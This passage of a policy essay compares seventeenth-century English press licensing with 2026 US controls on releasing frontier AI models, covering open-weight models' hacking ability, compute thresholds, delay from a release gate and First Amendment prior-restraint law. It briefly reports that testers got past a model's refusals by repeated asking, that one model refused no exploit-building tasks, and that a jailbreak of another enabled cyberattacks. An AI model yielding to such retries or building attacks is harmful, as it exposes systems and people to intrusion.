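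Printers also put false names and addresses on their books, and sometimes the people enforcing the rules were responsible. The 1,500 copies Mearne's agents seized were of *A Treatise of Baptism*, published by the nonconformist bookseller Francis Smith. When the secretary of state demanded them, Mearne falsely said he had already left them with the Bishop of London. He eventually gave up most of them but seems to have kept some for himself and his friends. Two of his favourites then had the book reprinted with Smith's name and sign on it, so that Smith would be blamed if anyone found it. Robertson presumes Mearne took a share of the profits.

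Suppression made illegal printing profitable. In 1642 the Commons ordered the burning of a collection of Sir Edward Dering's speeches, and a gentleman from Kent complained that the book, which he could have bought for 14 pence the night before, now cost more than a crown (60 pence). Hobbes's *Leviathan* had once cost eight shillings, but Pepys paid 24 for a copy and some sellers charged 30. Stationers paid printers extra for unlicensed work. A high price is partly a sign of a ban's success, because it shows that the book has become harder to get, but it also rewards the next person who prints the book illegally.

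### Models outside the gate

On 16 June 2026, four days after the Commerce Department's directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of a model called GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's testing body, downloaded the model and tested it on its own servers. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its hacking ability was about that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a benchmark of building attacks from known flaws, it scored 21%, against 57% for Mythos Preview. That put it well behind the best American models, but it refused none of ten tasks in building such attacks, and by then anyone could have a copy.

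Britain's AI Security Institute also tested recent open models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards hardly hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was much better at hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that GLM-5.3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known vulnerabilities. Z.ai was then giving access only to selected security partners, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos. By October, *Open-weight models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at hacking. In one Epoch study, the model turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received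 the update. Each attack cost about $1,000.

GLM-5.2 has also helped defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used it in its defense when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both points seem right, so it's hard to say whether an open release helps attackers or defenders more.

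Neither the United States nor China has effectively restricted the release of open-weight models. The White House framework reportedly leaves them out, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington debated banning them last summer but decided against it. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, report that China proposed in October to require government approval before companies could share certain AI technologies abroad, but approval would be automatic for open-source releases. They also report that the US Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek from federal civilian procurement that month, which limits its sales to the government but doesn't stop anyone else from downloading its models.

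The DeepSeek order also faces the problem of the false imprint. Brand and Lambert say it is unclear how the order treats models fine-tuned from DeepSeek's or trained on its outputs. A developer could adjust a banned model and rename it. Examiners might recognise it from its behaviour or weights, but they would have to look, and the new publisher might not know where all of the model's training data came from.

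Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without getting its weights. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not reply to Axios, and the suggestion is unconfirmed. Carter's reprint is a loose parallel, since in both cases a rival needs only what the original publisher has already released. But Carter could reproduce the whole text, while a distilled model may miss some of the original's abilities.

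A thief who stole the weights would get all of the model's abilities, including those the company's safeguards normally block. Release approval cannot prevent theft, because the weights exist before anyone applies for approval, and this is one of the better arguments for a development licence. Refusing permission to release a model might even make stealing it or selling access to it more attractive, just as Parliament's order raised the price of Dering's speeches. A government that approves a list of early partners also has to worry that one of them will behave like Mearne.

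A company can also use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it, and a licence required only for release would not cover that use. The nearest parallel in the book trade is the manuscript that passed from hand to hand without being printed. L'Estrange tried to control manuscripts too, presumably because he saw that a rule about printing missed them. The gap is wider for AI, because a manuscript could have an effect only through its readers, whereas a model can write code, run experiments and, as the summer's accidents showed, break into other people's computers.

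### A hidden press and a hidden data centre

Despite these gaps, governments can track the equipment used to train frontier models more easily than they could track printing presses. A joiner and a smith could build a wooden press, and Waldegrave's helpers could move one by cart. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a building to hold them and a great deal of electricity. Only a few companies make the best chips, so a government can ask them who is buying, whereas there were too many joiners to question about presses.

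Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations. If a modern chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a thousand chips could complete that training in about five and a half months. Training Grok 4 in the same time would take about 86,000 chips, based on Epoch's more speculative estimate of 5 × 10^26 operations. A thousand chips could fit in an ordinary commercial building, but hiding 86,000 from a government that is looking for them would be extremely difficult.

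The trouble is that the smaller model was just as good on Epoch's overall index:

| Model | Release | Estimated training operations | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

The differences between the scores are within the margin of error. Kimi K2.5 reached roughly the level of GPT-5 in under six months and is estimated to have used less than a tenth of the computing. On these estimates, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's threshold of 10^26 operations would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5 or Kimi K2.5.

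Legislators could lower the threshold, but they would have to keep lowering it. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year (an invented rate), the thousand chips would fall to about 110 after two years. The newest models might still need enormous data centres, so officials could still find the companies that make them. But the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous doesn't rise as the newest models improve. Controlling computing power is therefore a good way to find the first developer to reach a dangerous ability, but a poor way to stop later ones.

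Running a finished model takes much less equipment than training it. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. Larger models still need powerful hardware, but their developers don't have to own it. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own machines.

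Attacks are getting cheaper as well. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far into the network, but an attacker can make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

### How long a gate delays a capability

Since open-weight models eventually catch up, a gate on closed models can only buy time. How much it buys depends on how long the gate holds a model back (H) and how long it takes for a model outside the gate to match it (M), both counted from the day on which the company would otherwise have released it. The delay in wide access to the capability is the shorter of the two:

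delay = min(H, M)

The most recent estimate of M comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each open-weight model, he counted the days between its release and the first day on which a public closed model had scored at least as well on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model when he wrote on 3 December, came out on 4 November and matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out in the 29 days since. M was therefore 64 days for Fable 5.1, and it is not yet known for Fable 5.2, which leads the index.

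Open models seem to take longer to catch up in hacking ability. In July, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. Epoch put it at 6 to 7 months in October, but the two groups used different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap widened again over the summer. The table uses Raschka's 64 days and the lower end of Epoch's range.

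| How long the gate holds a model | Delay if matched after 64 days | Delay if matched after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 days, as with the GPT-5.6 preview | 12 days | 12 days |
| 30 days, the limit in the June order | 30 days | 30 days |
| 90 days, as in the abandoned May draft | 64 days | 90 days |
| 1 year | 64 days | about 180 days |

The American reviews of 2026 were shorter than any of these lags, so open-weight models did not make them pointless. A long review would be largely pointless, because after 64 days in the first case, or six months in the second, everyone could download an open-weight model as good as the closed one that law-abiding customers were still waiting for.

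The formula leaves out safeguards, which matter a lot for closed models. If a company's safeguards stopped every attacker, attackers would have to wait for an open model whether or not the government held the closed one back, so the gate would not delay them. In practice some requests get through, and the gate delays only the harm those requests would have done. The gate does the most good when a company is about to publish a model's weights, but the White House framework reportedly exempts that case.

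If foreign developers instead rely on distillation and can't copy a model's abilities until the public can use it, holding the model back for 30 days also holds them back for 30 days. M is then H plus the time they need for copying, so it is always longer than H, and the capability is delayed for the gate's full length. The truth is probably in between, since Chinese developers clearly do a lot of their own research. A government that thinks distillation is the main reason they keep up has a better case for a long gate than one that thinks they would keep up without it.

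The answer also depends on which countries restrict their open-weight models. The best American open-weight model on 3 December, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out. If Congress required a licence for American open-weight models and China did not restrict its own, M would still be 64 days, because Kimi would still be available. If China restricted its best models and the United States did not restrict Ergo, M would rise to 175 days. An agreement covering both countries' open-weight models could therefore gain much more time than any American law on its own, provided that no third country released comparable models.

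A pre-release review can also make the lag look shorter than it is. Raschka measures the lag from a closed model's public release, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a 30-day review had delayed Fable 5.1 and Kimi had still arrived on the same day, the measured lag would have been 34 days instead of 64. Officials could easily conclude that open models were catching up faster, when their own review had caused the change.

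AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Thirty days is useful to a large software company that already knows what to look for, but it isn't much for a hospital that updates its computers twice a year. In Epoch's Firefox study, attacks worked even during the short interval between the publication of a fix and its delivery to users. A gate gives defenders more time to find flaws, but it doesn't speed up updates.

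### CAISI's staff and budget

Robertson notes that the 1640s had more measures against illegal printing than any other period in English history, and he blames their limited success on a lack of resources, because Parliament was fighting a war. The American testing body is also short of resources. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The report calls the body "tiny" and says it has lost staff, but gives no headcount.

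The body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it has no permanent leader. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has also run it since then. Representative Jay Obernolte, who has sponsored a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

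Most of that money would have to be spent on people. At AISI's prices, running a model through a simulated network ten times costs less than $1,000, but Zero Energy took five months to design and build. According to FedScoop, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI could use more resources and that the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector. IFP, a Washington think tank, says that officials rarely get briefings on frontier AI because there are too few experts to give them, and that the briefings they do get tend to be vague.

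CAISI has also lost some of its independence. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director. The Associated Press wrote in November that CAISI officials had been reporting to the White House informally. Some people hope this will bring the centre more money and influence, while critics fear the White House will alter or bury its findings. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had done so, because CAISI has stopped publishing its research. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 came out in July, and by August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

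More money would not give CAISI the power to search. Its agreements with companies are voluntary, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, so it can test a closed model only if the developer cooperates. Anyone can test an open-weight model, but only after its release. A Stationers' warden, by contrast, could enter a printing house and inspect the sheets on the press, though he first had to know which house to visit.

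## What courts require of a licensing system

An American licensing law for AI would face lawsuits as well as evasion. Judges would compare it partly to English press licensing, because the Supreme Court developed its rules on prior restraint with that history in mind.

### How the licenser entered American law

In his *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, the English jurist William Blackstone wrote in 1769 that the liberty of the press consists in "laying no previous restraints upon publications". It did not include freedom from punishment after publication. He thought a licenser would subject everyone's opinions to "the prejudices of one man".

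This was a narrow freedom, since a writer could publish without permission but still be imprisoned for what they published. America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* describes the American right at the founding as somewhat broader, protecting against most punishment as well as prior restraint, with an exception for seditious libel. American courts have since limited punishment much further, but they still treat prior restraint as more serious.

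In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court applied Blackstone's rule to Jay Near's *Saturday Press*, an antisemitic newspaper that had accused Minneapolis officials of protecting gangsters. A state court had shut the paper down and barred Near from publishing anything "malicious, scandalous and defamatory", so he could safely resume only if he satisfied a judge first. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes called this "the essence of censorship". The Court lifted the order by five votes to four, though anyone Near had libelled could still sue him.

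*Lovell v. City of Griffin* (1938) concerned a Georgia town's ordinance that required the city manager's written permission to distribute literature of any kind. Alma Lovell, a Jehovah's Witness, had handed out religious pamphlets without it. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that the struggle for a free press was "primarily directed against the power of the licensor", and he cited Milton's attack on that power. The Court held the whole ordinance void, so it didn't matter that Lovell had never applied for permission.

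Adam Thierer, a critic of AI licensing quoted by Encode AI, suggests that government control over model releases could violate the same principle. Lovell's case supports his argument only if releasing a model is enough like handing out a pamphlet, and courts have not decided whether it is.

### Four safeguards

The Supreme Court allows some licences that affect speech. A city can require a permit for a march, for example, because two marches can't use the same street at once. Mark and Scher argue in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that courts would probably accept approval of AI models on similar terms. The government would have to set clear standards, decide promptly, justify any refusal and give applicants access to a court.

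*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988) is the leading case on standards. The mayor of an Ohio city could refuse permits for newspaper racks, or attach any terms he thought necessary and reasonable. The Court objected that a newspaper might soften its coverage to stay on good terms with him. It also let the newspaper sue without applying for a permit, because self-censorship leaves no refusal for a judge to examine. Early modern press licensers had a written standard, but it would almost certainly fail today because it included "good Manners" and could vary with the subject of the book.

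*FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990) shows why a deadline has to cover the whole licensing process. Dallas gave its police chief 30 days to decide on a licence for a sexually oriented business. But the business also had to pass health, fire and building inspections, which had no time limit, so an adult bookshop could wait indefinitely. The English Act of 1662 set no deadline, and a licenser could stop a book by never ruling on the manuscript.

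The rules on judicial review and the burden of proof come mainly from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film without submitting it to Maryland's censors, though the state conceded they would have approved it. If the censors refused a film, the exhibitor had to sue and persuade the court, and in one earlier case the first ruling took four months. The Supreme Court shifted both burdens to the censor, who must either approve a film within a short fixed period or go to court and prove that the law does not protect it. The court must then decide quickly.

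The Court reasoned in part that because "the censor's business is to censor", a censor is likely to care less about free expression than a judge does. The 1662 Act did not require the licenser to give reasons or prove anything, and it provided no appeal from a refusal, so a rejected author's best hope was probably to find a more lenient chaplain to license the work.

Courts require less when a licence has little to do with content. Three justices in the Dallas case would not have made the city go to court, reasoning that an applicant with a business at stake has enough reason to sue. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a neutral permit rule for large park events did not need *Freedman*'s procedures. Mark and Scher take this to mean that neutral schemes need no procedural safeguards. That goes slightly too far, because the Court still required standards definite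 enough for a judge to check.

Courts might give this lighter treatment to an agency that tested models only for hacking ability. But the argument that applicants will sue is weaker for AI, because a company that needs approval for a new model every few months has a good reason not to sue the agency over the previous one.

### Whether a model is speech

The safeguards apply only if holding back a model restricts speech. The Supreme Court has not decided whether software or AI output is speech, and the answer may differ for a model's training code, its weights and the text it produces.

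The best-known case on code began when the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, that he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that his source code was speech. In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed and found that the licensing rules lacked firm standards, a definite time limit and judicial review. By then encryption licensing had moved to the Commerce Department's export regulations, which the department also used against Fable. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules and the case never produced a final ruling.

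Mark and Scher infer from the case that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Engineers read and discuss algorithms, whereas weights are enormous lists of numbers that instruct a machine. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. They say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code, but the panel left that question open. Their conclusion is still plausible, because hardly anyone publishes weights for people to read.

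Model weights may get some First Amendment protection even if they aren't speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, though paper and ink aren't speech either. Similarly, a rule that stops people from running a model also stops them from getting its answers.

One of the first judges to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech was sceptical. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son killed himself. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. The judge refused, writing that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The case later settled. The decision gives little guidance on licensing because it was an early trial-court ruling about liability for harm that had already happened.

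In *AI + 1A*, written for the free-market think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that the judge was plainly wrong. His argument rests on the listener's rights, so it doesn't require a machine to have rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold reasons that if people have a right to read a hostile government's magazine, they must also have a right to read a chatbot's answer.

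Barthold expects the reply that people are entitled only to whatever remains after the government has regulated the company. He answers with *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that punished booksellers for having obscene books in their shops even if they didn't know about them. Under the ordinance, booksellers would have stocked only books they had checked, and customers would have lost access to the rest. Barthold's second argument is that companies make editorial choices, much as newspaper editors do, when they select training data and set a model's guardrails.

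Barthold's argument is strong against a law that dictates what a chatbot may say about history or politics. FIRE, a free-speech group, also fears that officials could order particular answers if courts left AI output unprotected. Barthold's argument is weaker against a test of whether a model can break into a network, because the people in the court cases he cites wanted to read something, while an attacker wants the model to carry out a task.

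Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's output as the speech of the person using it, but not to give the model rights of its own. Courts would then have to decide how strictly to examine the licence. A content-neutral rule must be substantially related to an important government interest. If the rule targets particular content, it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test few laws pass.

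A test for biological weapons can treat all opinions alike and still count as aimed at content, because it singles out a subject. A court might therefore apply the stricter standard to that test and the milder one to the hacking test. Mandatory tests could also change what models say about other subjects, because training against one behaviour often has side effects that developers don't understand. Mark and Scher raise this objection themselves.

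Courts have mostly upheld rules aimed at what software does. Mark and Scher cite rulings on exports of nuclear reactor software and on files for making untraceable guns. The D.C. Circuit likewise rejected the claim that a ban on tools that break digital locks was a prior restraint on its face (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *Matthew Green v. DOJ*, 2024). In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, mainly because of the data the app collected. A licence based on a model's demonstrated hacking ability would probably survive if its procedure was fair.

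### National security and the hydrogen bomb

Even *Near* allowed for some prior restraints. Hughes wrote that nobody would question the government's power in wartime to stop a newspaper from publishing the sailing dates of troopships. The two best-known later cases had different outcomes.

In June 1971 the Nixon administration went to court to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled against the administration by six votes to three. In the opinion lawyers quote most, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Classification alone did not justify blocking publication. The decision came only 15 days after the first restraining order.

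In 1979 the US government won an order stopping *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, and that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear war. The order lasted about six months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, so no higher court ruled on Warren's decision.

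Stewart required near certainty of harm, while Warren accepted a doubtful probability because the possible loss was so large. Weighing the harm a licensing gate might prevent against the delay it causes is closer to Warren's reasoning. A 2% chance of disaster can justify a delay if the disaster is big enough, but it would fail Stewart's test. The Zero Energy results show that a model can do serious harm, but not that releasing it surely would.

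The *Progressive* case also shows that a restraint no longer serves its purpose when the same information is available elsewhere. If Anthropic was right that much weaker models could reproduce Amazon's finding, the government would have had trouble showing that switching off Fable prevented anything. The government would have a stronger case for stopping a developer from publishing a model's weights if no other public model had the same ability, because nobody could undo the release.

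Mark and Scher see an easier route in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Court let the government forbid Americans from training designated terrorist groups in peaceful negotiation, without proof that an attack was near. Mark and Scher compare such training with releasing a model that terrorists could use. But the law in *Holder* punished people for helping particular groups and did not require anyone to get a licence. The Court also stressed that the law did not restrict independent speech. A company that publishes a model for everybody is not working with a terrorist group, even if one downloads it.

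### The 2026 controls under the four safeguards

No court has tested the 2026 release controls against these rules. The directive of 12 June was a licence requirement in the ordinary sense. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic had to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring Mythos or Fable, or giving any foreign national access to either model.

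Lawyers disagree about whether Commerce had the power to require this. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the authority plausible. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and this rule readily covers model weights. But ordinary users never receive the weights, since they only send questions and get answers. Export controls had not traditionally covered remote use of software, and in January the House passed a bill that would extend them to it.

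Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. Commerce's rules don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce might reply by pointing to distillation, but if the possibility of extraction doesn't make sharing object code an export, it is hard to see why it should make access to a chatbot one. The objection seems right for ordinary users. Congress could remove it by passing the House bill, but the constitutional questions would remain.

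The directive does badly on standards. Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in a few listed countries, but the directive covered foreigners from every country and did not say which military use Commerce feared. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless". The June order is better in principle because it relies on a benchmark of hacking ability. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the benchmark as a sound basis for a future mandatory system. But the benchmark is classified, so developers can't plan around it, even if a judge could read it in private.

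The directive had no deadline either. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, it stayed in force until Commerce sent another letter, which happened after 18 days. The June order comes close to repeating Dallas's mistake of setting no deadline for inspections, because its 30-day limit does not cover the partners' stage.

Judicial review was weak as well. Congress exempted export licensing from the statute companies usually use to challenge federal agencies, which leaves them mainly with claims that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic made neither claim. It chose to work with the government instead, according to HSF Kramer (2026).

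OpenAI had even less to appeal, since officials had only asked it to limit GPT-5.6. But a request can still be a prior restraint, as the Supreme Court found in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, and the Court rejected the claim that this was only advice. OpenAI would have had to show an implied threat, and its best evidence would have been the Fable shutdown two weeks earlier.

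*Freedman* puts the burden of proof on the government, but Commerce acted first, without warning, and Anthropic had to persuade it to relent. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a working cyber weapon possible and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious. A judge could have heard both sides within days, as judges did in 1971. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused, the refusal also supports Conner's claim that the government punished a company for saying no.

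Steptoe, a law firm, describes Anthropic's promises about future launches as conditions of Fable's return. If they were conditions, they resemble the terms Lakewood's mayor could attach to a permit. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that Commerce often sends private letters of this kind about chip exports to China, and that public guidance would have ended the speculation about its motives.

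### Lawsuits over the controls

The main challenge came from Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in California that makes software for lawyers and employed Canadian developers who lost access to Fable. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Legion sued on 23 June and called the harm to its business "existential". Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export, emergency-powers and administrative procedure statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable falls under an exemption for "informational materials", which Congress wrote to protect the flow of ideas across borders.

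Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed the main reason for an injunction. Challenges to export licensing often end before a court reaches the constitutional question, as Bernstein's did. In *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Department of State* (2020), a law firm's challenge to arms-export rules ended this way because the court decided that the rules didn't cover what the firm wanted to say. Courts can hear an expired dispute if it is likely to recur and always ends too soon for a ruling. An 18-day shutdown might qualify, but the plaintiff would have to show that it could happen to them again.

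In another lawsuit, filed in September, the watchdog group Protect Democracy seeks the text of the August framework, the list of trusted partners and any records of the government's legal authority. Its complaint describes a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government says the framework is exempt partly under a rule that mostly protects internal advice, which seems an odd description of a final policy meant for companies to follow.

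In a lawsuit from November, four nonprofits ask a court to freeze frontier development at five companies (Nagle, 2026, *Just the Docs*). If training a model involves protected speech, that order would be a prior restraint, because *Near* also concerned a judge's order rather than a licenser's refusal.

### Approval of ordinary products

The First Amendment is widely understood to let the government require approval of aircraft and medicines before sale. A drug company has to prove that its product is safe and effective, the review can take most of a year, and judges usually defer to the agency's scientists. If courts treat a frontier model the same way, Congress could put the burden of proof on the developer and allow a much longer review than *Freedman* allows.

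Mark and Scher argue that an agency would still need new authority from Congress, because courts doubt that old statutes give officials power over questions of great economic importance. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a revised version of their paper, adds that the government must define when a developer gains a legal interest in its model. The Constitution generally requires notice and a hearing before officials take that interest away, so a company whose model is already on sale has a better claim than one still waiting for approval. In an emergency, officials can act first, as they do when they seize spoiled food, but they must give the owner a hearing afterwards.

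## How press licensing ended and what replaced it

Press licensing in England ended without a court ruling. The Licensing Act of 1662 had an expiry date, and in 1695 the House of Commons refused to renew it. Several people who would let a government hold back AI models also want a time limit, so the effect of the English one is relevant to their proposals.

### A two-year law that lasted for decades

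Parliament passed the Act for two years, then renewed it in 1664 and again in 1665, this time until the end of the first session of the next Parliament. Charles II then kept the same Parliament for about thirteen years, so nobody had to defend the Act again until 1679.

By then a new Parliament was fighting the King over whether his Catholic brother James should inherit the throne. Charles sent the members home in May, and the Act lapsed. The lapse seems to have been a by-product of the succession crisis, since Parliament had not decided that the press should be free. Willinsky (2017), in *When the Law Advances Access to Learning*, recounts that Parliament revived the Act for seven years in 1685, when James became king, and renewed it in March 1693 for only two more.

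Licensing had lost many of its supporters by 1693. Edmund Bohun, then the licenser, complained of having to read "six or eight hours in a day" (Kazan 2023, *Liberating the Press*). He lost his post that January, seventeen days after approving a pamphlet that called William and Mary conquerors. Eleven members of the House of Lords protested against the renewal of licensing because it put all learning under "a mercenary, and, perhaps ignorant, Licenser".

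In January 1695 a Commons committee recommended renewing the Licensing Act again. The House rejected the recommendation on 11 February without counting votes. The Lords then put the Act back into a general bill for continuing temporary laws, and the Commons sent them its reasons for taking it out. The Lords gave way on 18 April. Parliament's *Continuance of Laws Act 1694* continued other laws "found beneficial and useful" but not the Licensing Act, which expired on 3 May.

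### Locke's memorandum

The philosopher John Locke had circulated a memorandum against the Act among his Whig friends in Parliament in December 1694. His closest ally there was Edward Clarke, the MP for Taunton, who later presented the Commons' reasons.

In part of the memorandum, Locke defended free speech. Robertson (2020), in *Habermas and the English Public Sphere Reconsidered*, quotes his complaint that the Act's terms were so broad that a book could pass only if it suited whoever governed Church or State. Locke warned that a licenser might one day find it heretical to say that the Earth moves. He compared licensing to "gagging a man for fear he should talk heresy or sedition", and wanted people to be free to print whatever they might say aloud and to answer for it afterwards if they broke the law.

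He proposed instead that every book carry the name of its printer or bookseller, who would answer for the contents as if he had written them unless he could produce the person who gave him the text.

Locke was angrier about the Stationers, whom he called a "lazy, ignorant Company". They held the rights to the classical authors, printed them badly and charged too much, while the Dutch, whose trade was free, sold books more cheaply. He cited a fine foreign edition of Cicero, with new corrections, which the Company seized and kept for a long time. Locke thought it absurd for anyone to own the works of writers who had lived before printing existed. He suggested that rights bought from living authors might end 50 or 70 years after the author's death or the first printing.

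### The Commons' eighteen reasons

On 17 April 1695, the House of Commons approved eighteen reasons for not renewing the Licensing Act. By a rough count, twelve concern trade, imports or the ownership of books. The Commons complained that the Stationers could refuse to register a harmless book, or register someone else's work as their own. It also objected that scholars had to pay an "extravagant Price" for "ill and incorrect Editions" of the classics, and that printers who had trained for years could not practise their trade because the Act limited their numbers.

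The rules on imports were especially bad. A customs officer could open a parcel of books only in the presence of a Stationer and a scholar appointed by the bishops. The Act set no deadline for them to come, so an importer could go bankrupt waiting, and wet books might rot. An officer could lose his job for opening a parcel of books without them, although he couldn't know it contained books until he opened it.

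Only two of the reasons deal directly with the licenser's work. The Act set no fee for a licence, which had allowed "great Oppression". It also banned "offensive" books without defining them, so that if James had stayed on the throne, books against Catholicism would have counted as offensive. (The Journal has "would not have been", evidently a slip.)

The other four concern searches, excessive penalties, a special exemption for the printer John Streater, and the Act's ineffectiveness. The Commons pointed out that the Act set no penalty for printing sedition, which the ordinary courts already punished, but set heavy penalties for matters that affected neither Church nor State. There is some evidence that licensing itself was failing too. Kazan reports that the bibliographer D. F. McKenzie examined 458 items printed in 1668 and found the required licence in only 52, about 11 per cent, though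 a printer might have a licence and not print it.

The Victorian historian Macaulay concluded from the list that the Commons had said "not a word" on whether unlicensed printing was a good thing. Deazley largely agrees that free speech had little to do with it. Robertson thinks this goes too far, because he traces the complaint about "offensive" books to Locke's memorandum and cites an MP who told Bohun in January 1694 that one side of the House opposed "any restraint of the press". Kazan offers another explanation. The arguments against licensing were decades old, but by the 1690s people had grown more doubtful of the Crown's power to grant monopolies, and new institutions of public credit, founded from 1694, needed reliable news.

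The list is imperfect evidence of what MPs believed, because they wrote it to persuade the Lords, who included the bishops. Complaints about rotting books were safer than an attack on the Church's right to judge doctrine. But the Commons' plans for a replacement Act are harder to reconcile with a principled stand against licensing. On the day they rejected the old Act, they set up a committee under Clarke to draft a new one, and its bill kept licensing for books on divinity, law, history and state affairs.

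Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Locke's Second Treatise on Government (1690)*, describes how the new bill failed. It would have freed books on science, philosophy and art from licensing, and required printers to put their names on what they printed. But it did not protect the owners of titles, and the Stationers petitioned that they and many widows would be "utterly ruined". The court and the bishops also complained that the bill did not secure property, but Clarke and a friend told Locke that each party meant something different by this. The court wanted the power to grant patents, and the Stationers wanted their Register to decide who owned what. The two men thought the bishops joined in because property was "a very popular word, which Licensor is not". The session ended with the bill still in committee. Locke himself accepted no control before publication. Kemp (2019), in *Locke the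 Censor, Locke the Anti-Censor*, endorses an earlier correction by the historian Mark Goldie on this point.

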